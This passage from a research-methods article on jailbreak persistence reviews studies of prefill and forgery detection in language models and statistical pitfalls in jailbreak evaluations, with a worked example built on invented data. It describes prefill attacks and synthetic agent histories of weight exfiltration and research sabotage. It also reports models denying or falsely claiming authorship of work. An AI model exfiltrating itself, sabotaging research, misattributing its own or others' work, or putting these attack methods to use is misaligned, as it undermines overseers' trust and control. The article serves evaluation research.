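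The researchers also tried absurd styles, including pirate dialect, text in capitals and cutesy internet slang. Sonnet 4.5 flagged over 99% of these texts, and Opus 4.5 flagged 88 to 93%. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of the text in capitals and 96% of the slang. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with chance-level scores detect tampering when the style is foreign enough. That is true of Gemma, but Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged less than 8% of even the slang.

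An absurd forgery is a useful first test for any model in a persistence experiment. If the model claims a forged reply written in a pirate's voice as its own, its failure to flag a subtler forgery is very weak evidence of whether it processed that text as foreign.

### How the question changes the answer

Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning under the most effective questioning, but this figure depends heavily on how the researchers inserted the text. Models such as Opus 4.5 don't let users insert text into their hidden reasoning, so the researchers put a visible block marked as thinking at the start of the answer. When Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts on this kind of tampering, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually the visible block.

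Forged past replies have no such block. For these replies, letting the model reason or describing the signs of tampering to it raised balanced accuracy to between 69% and 72%. If false positives stayed near zero, the model detected about 40% of the forgeries, compared with 9% under the standard question. Asking only whether the model had written every word, with no mention of an attack, lowered detection for every kind of tampering.

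Warning the model at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. However, the model also departed from its own unaltered replies in 12% of conversations, up from 1%. A warning can therefore reduce persistence after genuine lapses as well as forged ones, so the experimenter should mention tampering only in the separate copy of the conversation used for the authorship question.

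Four of the same researchers had earlier worked on *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues, March 2026), which found that the ability was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared spontaneously in normal conversation, though it distinguished recent Claude models from the rest. The later paper calls prefill awareness "substantial" in frontier models, but many of its results fit the earlier description.

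In one test, researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, in versions with a reply either left alone or replaced. When asked to rate how likely the reply was to have been inserted, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini did so only 34% of the time, worse than guessing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1% of its replies.

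A model's failure to mention a forgery is therefore not evidence that it missed it. The test also doesn't measure self-recognition, because the original replies came from existing datasets rather than from the tested models. A model could score well by noticing that one reply didn't match the others. It would have the same clue if a forged lapse appeared among several genuine replies, but not if the history contained only one assistant turn.

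### Harmful histories

Wang and colleagues repeated the preference test with 331 questions on ethics and on statements about topics such as power-seeking. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it almost never said that someone else had written the text. Instead, it blamed a leading question or described the earlier answer as its own mistake.

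This is strong evidence that a return to refusal is not a sign that the model detected the forgery. The model resisted more often on these questions because their content mattered more to it, but it was no better at noticing the tampering.

A separate test, called a misalignment-continuation evaluation, checked whether models would carry on with an AI agent's misconduct. It used 500 synthetic histories in which the agent did something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights without permission or sabotaging research. The researchers cut each history shortly before another harmful step and asked the model for its next action. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models pointed out what had gone wrong in less than 10% of cases. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%.

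When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the fabricated histories. If it recognized them as forgeries, the test could overstate how safe it is, since it might have behaved well only because it knew the misconduct wasn't its own. But the researchers don't have a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model denies misconduct that is its own. They couldn't easily get Opus 4.5 to misbehave this badly by itself, so they had no genuine histories to ask about. If it would also deny 85% of its real misconduct, the 88% would mostly reflect a habit of denying responsibility.

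A persistence experiment can supply the missing control, because a jailbreak produces real lapses. The experimenter can ask the same authorship question after the genuine history and after the one with another model's answer, and compare how often the model says it wrote the answer. Both histories contain the jailbreak, so its presence can't explain any difference.

### Agent transcripts and misleading clues

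Wang and colleagues had genuine controls for harmless work. Six models produced transcripts of software repairs, simulated agent tasks and ordinary chats, then judged whether transcripts were their own. The results depended on the setting. With the basic question, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80% on software repairs and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2's was 41% on repairs and 74% on chats.

Wording also mattered here, but in a different way. Reasoning had helped Opus 4.5 in the preference test, yet on software repairs it scored 52% with reasoning. A question that works well in one setting therefore needs retesting in the next.

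The researchers identified three ways in which these scores can mislead:

- GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a software repair if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process.
- Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every software repair, including most of its own successful ones. On other models' work alone, it would have looked like an excellent detector.
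- The testing software added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. People reading the transcript couldn't see the tags, but Opus 4.5 could, and it sometimes cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own.

Keeping the tags shifted Opus 4.5's answers by 24 percentage points on chats. On software repairs, the answers shifted about nine points in the other direction, a difference of only four of 47 transcripts.

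All three problems could affect a jailbreak study. A lapse is a kind of failure, so a model that tends to attribute successes to itself might fail to identify its genuine lapses as its own. Hidden tags are easier to deal with, because the experimenter can inspect the exact input sent to the model and save and reload the genuine reply in the same way as the forgery.

### Asking models whether they meant it

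In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 harmful requests. Each model answered once normally and once with a prefill that pushed it to comply. They then asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

They define the recognition gap as:

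recognition gap = share of normal replies claimed as intended − share of prefilled replies claimed as intended

The main results cover only requests where the prefill changed whether a safety classifier rated the reply safe. On those, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. They claimed only about 48% of their normal replies, so they did not necessarily recognise the prefilled replies they didn't claim as forged. The gap between the two rates averaged about 23 points and ranged from 74 points for Qwen3 14B to −9 for Gemma 3 4B, which claimed more of its prefilled replies than its normal ones.

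The question is also a poor test of authorship, because a model can call its reply an accident without denying that it wrote it. Gemma models most often blamed a failure of their safety protocols, which implies that the output was theirs. Llama models usually cited their policies, and Qwen models usually said that they hadn't intended the reply. The models did write most of each prefilled reply, so a claim of ownership is partly correct.

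The label "claimed" also covers some odd answers. Across all the prefilled replies, 62.5% of the Qwen models' claims restated the model's ethical principles. One example was a statement that the model does not produce explicit content, which reads more like a denial. Only 10.6% of the claims were plain statements that the model had meant what it said.

When Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim instead asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen models said no almost every time, whether or not there had been a prefill. Qwen3 14B's gap was zero on this question, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B still had gaps of 24 and 27 points. Asking only one of the two questions could lead to opposite conclusions about Qwen3 14B, depending on which one was asked.

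### Removing the ability to refuse

To find out whether the gap came from the refusal mechanism, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Earlier research had found that removing this direction suppresses refusals. They edited the weights of six models to remove it and ran the test again. As a control, they removed random directions from five of them. These are the recognition gaps in percentage points, over all 1,085 requests:

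| Model | Original | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing the refusal direction nearly closed the gap in all five models. But removing a random direction also closed much of it in four of them, and in Qwen3 14B it worked about as well as removing the refusal direction. Only Gemma 3 27B showed a clear difference between the two. The researchers therefore say the refusal direction is enough to account for the gap but isn't the only thing that affects it.

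Another problem with this test is that the edited models also wrote the replies they were asked about, and they complied with more harmful requests even without a prefill. This made the normal and prefilled replies more alike, which could close the gap even if the edit had no effect on how a model judges authorship. A better test would use saved conversations from the original model and have the edited model answer only the final question.

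### Training models to report prefills

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim trained nine of the models to claim their normal replies and disown their prefilled ones. All three training methods widened the gap in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from models claiming more of their normal replies. The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering, so the models seem to have learned how to answer one particular question.

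The training also made most models more vulnerable to prefills. On Gemma 3 27B, attack success rose from about 40% to between 66% and 68%. When the researchers rescored the replies with a larger safety classifier, success rose for every combination of model and method except one, where it fell by 0.9 points.

They suggest that this happens because a model uses the same weights to write a harmful reply and to answer questions about it, so training it to answer the questions also changes how it writes the reply. That is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. Either way, a model trained to report forgeries is no longer a fair substitute for the original, because its compliance has changed.

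### Recognition or a late refusal

When a model disowns a harmful reply, it may have recognised that someone else wrote it. It may also be refusing late, because the follow-up question starts a new assistant turn, and a new turn was enough to restore refusals in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim have some evidence on this from harmless prefills. They took the model's own answers to general-knowledge questions, cut them to the length of the harmful prefills, and used them to start the replies to the harmful requests:

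| Model | Normal replies claimed | Claimed after a harmful prefill | Claimed after a harmless prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 41% | 64% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84% | 42% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49% | 35% | 14% |

The Qwen models claimed harmless prefilled replies as their own as often as normal ones, which fits the idea that disowning a harmful reply is a late refusal. The Gemma models disowned the harmless replies even more often than the harmful ones, so harmful content can't be the whole explanation for Gemma. But Gemma could have called the harmless replies accidents just because they were irrelevant, without recognising that someone else had written them. One example is a paragraph about photosynthesis in response to a request for a phishing email.

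The preference test by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that some models detect something besides harmful content. Opus 4.5 flagged harmless, relevant text and never flagged an untouched conversation, so late refusals can't explain its flags. But it also flagged words it had written itself on instruction, and it missed nearly all the text that imitated its ordinary replies. It seems to detect whether text resembles its usual writing, which isn't quite the same as detecting whether it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that models have lower entropy on their own text also concerns how expected the words are.

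An experimenter can separate recognition from late refusal in a jailbreak study by asking the model whether it wrote each of four kinds of reply: its own harmful and harmless replies, and another model's harmful and harmless replies to the same requests. If the model is refusing late, it will deny writing harmful replies more often than harmless ones, whoever wrote them. If it recognises foreign text, it will deny writing the other model's replies more often than its own, whether or not they are harmful. Both effects may appear together. A model that denies writing 60% of its own harmful replies and 70% of forged ones has noticed something about the forgeries, but recognition should be measured by the 10-point difference, not the 70%.

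Even if the model detects a forgery, that may not affect what it does next. The experimenter can test this by splitting the forged lapses into two groups by how often the model flags them, then comparing persistence between the groups. The groups need similar harmfulness scores, because a blatantly harmful forgery may be easier to flag and more likely to prompt a refusal. If persistence is the same in both groups, noticing the forgery probably doesn't explain why forged lapses wear off sooner.

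## Reading the results: a worked example

Once a judge has scored the follow-up requests, the conclusion depends on which success rates the experimenter compares. The data set in this example is invented. It starts from 400 genuine lapses, each paired with one plainly worded harmful request on a different subject. The same 400 requests follow every kind of history:

| History before the new request | Requests answered | Success rate |
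|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4% |
| Genuine: the jailbreak and the model's own reply | 184 | 46% |
| Neutral prompt: the first request in plain words, then the same reply | 140 | 35% |
| Another model's reply, after the plain request | 124 | 31% |
| Quotation: the plain request and the model's reply, both inside a user message | 36 | 9% |
| Harmless: a harmless request and the model's own reply | 20 | 5% |

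The data set has a deliberate flaw. The other model's reply follows the plain request, whereas in the matched design it follows the jailbreak. Comparing this history with the genuine one therefore changes both the request and the source of the reply.

### Differences and their intervals

Another 400 requests would give slightly different rates, so each difference needs a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for a success rate p measured on n independent requests:

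standard error (SE) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

standard error of a difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

95% interval = difference ± 1.96 × standard error of the difference

For 46% and 31%, the standard errors are 2.49 and 2.31 points, which gives 3.40 points for the difference. The gap of 15 points therefore has an interval of about 8 to 22. These are the main comparisons, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | What changes |
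|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine − none | 42 | 36.8 to 47.2 | The whole earlier exchange |
| Harmless − none | 1 | −1.9 to 3.9 | The presence of any earlier exchange |
| Genuine − another model | 15 | 8.3 to 21.7 | The jailbreak and the author |
| Genuine − neutral prompt | 11 | 4.2 to 17.8 | The jailbreak |
| Neutral prompt − another model | 4 | −2.5 to 10.5 | The author |
| Neutral prompt − quotation | 26 | 20.5 to 31.5 | Who appears to have written the reply |
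| Quotation − none | 5 | 1.6 to 8.4 | The presence of the quoted exchange |

With seven comparisons, one could look significant by chance. Holm's correction, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies across all comparisons, requires stronger evidence when there are more of them. It doesn't change any conclusion here.

Of the 15-point gap, 11 points appear when the experimenter removes the jailbreak but keeps the model's own reply. Only four appear when the author changes, so the full gap isn't good evidence for self-recognition, even though its interval is well above zero. If authorship made no difference, about 23% of experiments this size would still produce a gap of at least four points in either direction. The four-point result is therefore consistent with no effect of authorship, but also with an effect of ten points.

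The split between prompt and author could also differ if the experimenter changed the author first. Checking this would require the missing condition, in which the other model's reply follows the jailbreak. If the success rate in that condition were 42%, authorship would account for four points with or without the jailbreak. If it were 36%, authorship would account for ten points when the jailbreak is present, and self-recognition would seem much more plausible.

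The quotation result is more informative. The model's reply adds 31 points to the baseline when it appears in the assistant's turn and 5 when the user quotes it. A drop this large supports character inference over imitation. Imitation can still explain some of it, because quoting the reply also breaks the pattern of turns.

The harmless history barely matters in this data set, but it can matter a lot in practice. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for unflattering opinions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its problems. When the models first answered a harmless question on the same topic, all nine became less likely to give the opinion, by 17.8 points on average. Using this harmless history as the baseline, instead of no history, would have changed the study's conclusion for five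 of the nine.

### How many requests would settle it

For independent samples, the number of requests needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 35% and 31%, n is about 2,170, more than five times the 400 requests per condition in the invented experiment. That experiment has only about a 22% chance of detecting a real four-point difference. The smallest difference it could detect with 80% probability is about nine points.

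Pairing the two answers to each request reduces the number of requests needed, because it removes the variation that comes from some requests being easier than others under any history. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 1,080 requests would be enough. The same correlation would narrow the interval in the existing data to between −0.6 and 8.6 points, which still includes zero.

Sampling more answers to the same requests reduces the margin of error less than adding requests does. In Jordan's data for Claude Opus 5, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten, with 60 questions, reduced the margin from 12.9 to 8.6 points. Raising the number of questions from 10 to 60, with ten answers each, reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

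An experimenter who wants to claim that authorship makes no difference has to show that any difference is too small to matter. An interval that includes zero doesn't show this, because a small experiment can produce one even when the effect is large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which researchers set before they collect the data. If the experimenter decides that a difference under five points is negligible, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5. When the true difference is zero, the experiment needs about 1,860 independent requests per condition to have an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

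The same paper includes two checks that would be useful here. The first is a null test, which compares two samples of the same model and should show no difference. In a persistence study, the experimenter could run the genuine history twice. The second is a positive control, which introduces a change with a known effect that the experiment should detect. For this, the experimenter could remove a jailbreak already known to have an effect.

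### Changing one result at a time

Each row below changes one result, or adds one, and leaves the rest of the data set alone. The changed rates are also invented.

| New result | Which account gains | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's reply scores 35%, the same as the model's own | Imitation and character inference gain equally, and self-recognition loses | The other model's reply reads too much like the model's own |
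| After a genuine lapse, success is 46% on the same topic and 5% on a new one | Imitation | The model infers a speaker who is permissive about one topic only |
| A paraphrase of the model's reply, after the plain request, scores 10% | Self-recognition, if the other model's reply drops as well | The paraphrase lost details or added warnings |
| The quotation scores 33% | Imitation | The model recognises the quoted style as the assistant's |
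| One fabricated refusal after the compliant reply brings success from 35% down to 4% | Imitation, slightly | A refusal is very strong evidence of a strict speaker |

Damage to the reply from paraphrasing is a likelier explanation for the drop to 10% than self-recognition. The drop alone would fit self-recognition, because the paraphrase changes only the wording and keeps the information. But the other model's reply is just as foreign, and it still scores 31%. If both scored about 10%, self-recognition would be a much better explanation, so an experimenter shouldn't interpret either number alone.

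The same-topic result needs its own baseline, because the 4% rate comes from a different set of requests.

Both imitation and character inference predict that a fabricated refusal will reduce compliance, so the size of the drop matters. In the earlier two-speaker example, a success rate of 35% corresponds to a 49% probability of the permissive speaker. One refusal reduces that probability to 22% and the success rate to about 17%. If the success rate instead returned to 4%, the refusal would have had a much larger effect than the example assumes. A model that mainly copies the latest reply would produce this drop, and so would one that infers a character and assigns permissive speakers a very low probability of refusing. The result would clearly contradict only the claim that a conversation can't recover from a lapse.

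A refusal can also change compliance on its own. Jordan had each model refuse an unrelated request before asking for the opinion. This raised compliance by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. An experimenter who plants a refusal after a lapse should therefore also test the same model with a refusal but no lapse.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real answers to harmful requests, and it can count harmless replies as answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two kinds of mistake combine:

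expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real answers that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as answers. If neither rate varies between conditions, the judge's errors shrink the measured differences between conditions but don't reverse them. For example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, every measured difference is 88% of the true one.

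If a judge makes different kinds of mistakes on two systems, their measured success rates can differ even when their true rates are the same. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

Much smaller differences in the judge's accuracy could explain the four-point gap in the invented data. Suppose the true rate is 37% for both authors and the FPR is 2%. If the judge recognises 90% of the real answers after the model's own reply and 80% after the other model's, the measured rates are about 35% and 31%. A lower TPR after the other model's replies exaggerates the effect of authorship, and a lower TPR after the model's own replies hides it.

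One plausible cause is that some answers open with an apology. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added one refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers that judges had correctly identified. Three small chat-model judges then changed their verdicts in 39 to 88% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a classifier trained for the task. If forged replies make a model more likely to apologise before it complies, a small chat-model judge will undercount compliance in that condition.

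False positives matter most when the true rate is low. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, and the best had false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The 4% baseline in the invented data could consist entirely of mistakes, though a judge should do better on plain refusals than on the ambiguous replies in those sets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse when a request counts as answered if any of several samples passes. With a false positive rate of 4% and ten independent samples per request, a model that never complied would appear to answer about 34% of requests.

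Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that reverses the formula:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting for a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% raises the genuine rate from 46% to 50%, lowers the baseline from 4% to 2.3%, and increases the four-point gap to 4.5 points. The experimenter has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled answers, and the uncertainty in those estimates widens the interval.

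Estimating those error rates separately for each condition is safest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that using one set of estimates for every group requires justification, and that even a modest remaining bias can give the difference between two nearly tied groups the wrong sign. Adding judges is no substitute for human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found several types of harmful request on which four judges almost always agreed and were consistently wrong.

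The judge should receive only the new request and the new answer, as in Jordan's study, because harmful text from earlier in the conversation could influence the verdict. Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if two judges agreed that it was, and kept disputed replies in the total. The judges disagreed more often in some conditions than in others, so discarding those replies could have biased the comparison.

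### Mistakes in selecting and counting requests

The model would answer some supposedly harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Published success rates on that set, with no jailbreak, ranged from 31% to 52%. Such requests raise second-turn success but shrink its excess over the baseline. If the model always answered 100 of the 400 requests in the invented data, and answered the rest at the original rates, the genuine rate would rise to 59.5% and the baseline to 28%, so persistence would fall from 42 percentage points to 31.5.

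Screening for requests that the model refuses solves this problem, but using the screening result as the baseline can exaggerate persistence. A model may refuse a request once by chance, so the compliance rate from screening is too low. The experimenter needs to ask the same requests again in new conversations. Jordan's study shows how much compliance rates can change on retesting. It selected requests that models sometimes answered and sometimes refused, and compliance was 42.3% during selection but 23.1% when the models responded to them again.

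Keeping only successful jailbreaks in the genuine condition favours it if the forged condition also includes failures. Suppose half the jailbreaks fail, and forged replies lead to 46% success after a successful jailbreak and 20% after a failed one. The forged condition then averages 33%, 13 points below the genuine condition's 46%, even though authorship has no effect. Building every condition from the same successful jailbreaks prevents this. Those jailbreaks are still stronger than average, so the 11-point difference probably overstates what a typical jailbreak contributes.

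Counting several follow-ups from one conversation as independent doesn't push the difference in either direction, but it makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 400 requests came from only 40 lapses, with ten follow-ups each. The variance grows by this factor, where m is the number of follow-ups per lapse and ρ is the correlation between their results:

variance factor = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 400 requests give about as much information as 108 independent ones. If the conditions are treated as separate samples, the interval for the jailbreak's 11-point effect would widen to between −2 and 24 points, so the experimenter could no longer tell the effect from zero. In one real evaluation that Miller analysed, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. An experimenter can allow for related requests by resampling whole lapses instead of single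 requests. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that such methods still understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, so adding lapses is better than relying on the correction.

If the genuine history keeps the model's private reasoning and the forged history has none, the comparison can be biased in either direction. Reasoning that justified the first answer makes the model more compliant in the genuine condition, which exaggerates the effect of authorship, while reasoning that recorded doubts does the opposite. The matched design avoids this bias by removing the reasoning from every history, but persistence may then differ from persistence in the full system that people use.

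A provider's filter can block a conversation before the model answers. Counting these blocks as refusals makes persistence look weaker than it is, especially for the history that triggers the filter most. Suppose the model would answer 35% of requests after either author's reply, but the filter blocks a random 10% of conversations containing the other model's reply. The measured rate for that condition falls to 31.5%, and this 3.5-point drop is almost as large as the four-point gap. Jordan recorded such blocks separately from refusals during screening. In a persistence study, the experimenter can report the number of blocks in each condition and calculate the differences twice, once with all requests and once excluding from every condition any request that was blocked in at least one.
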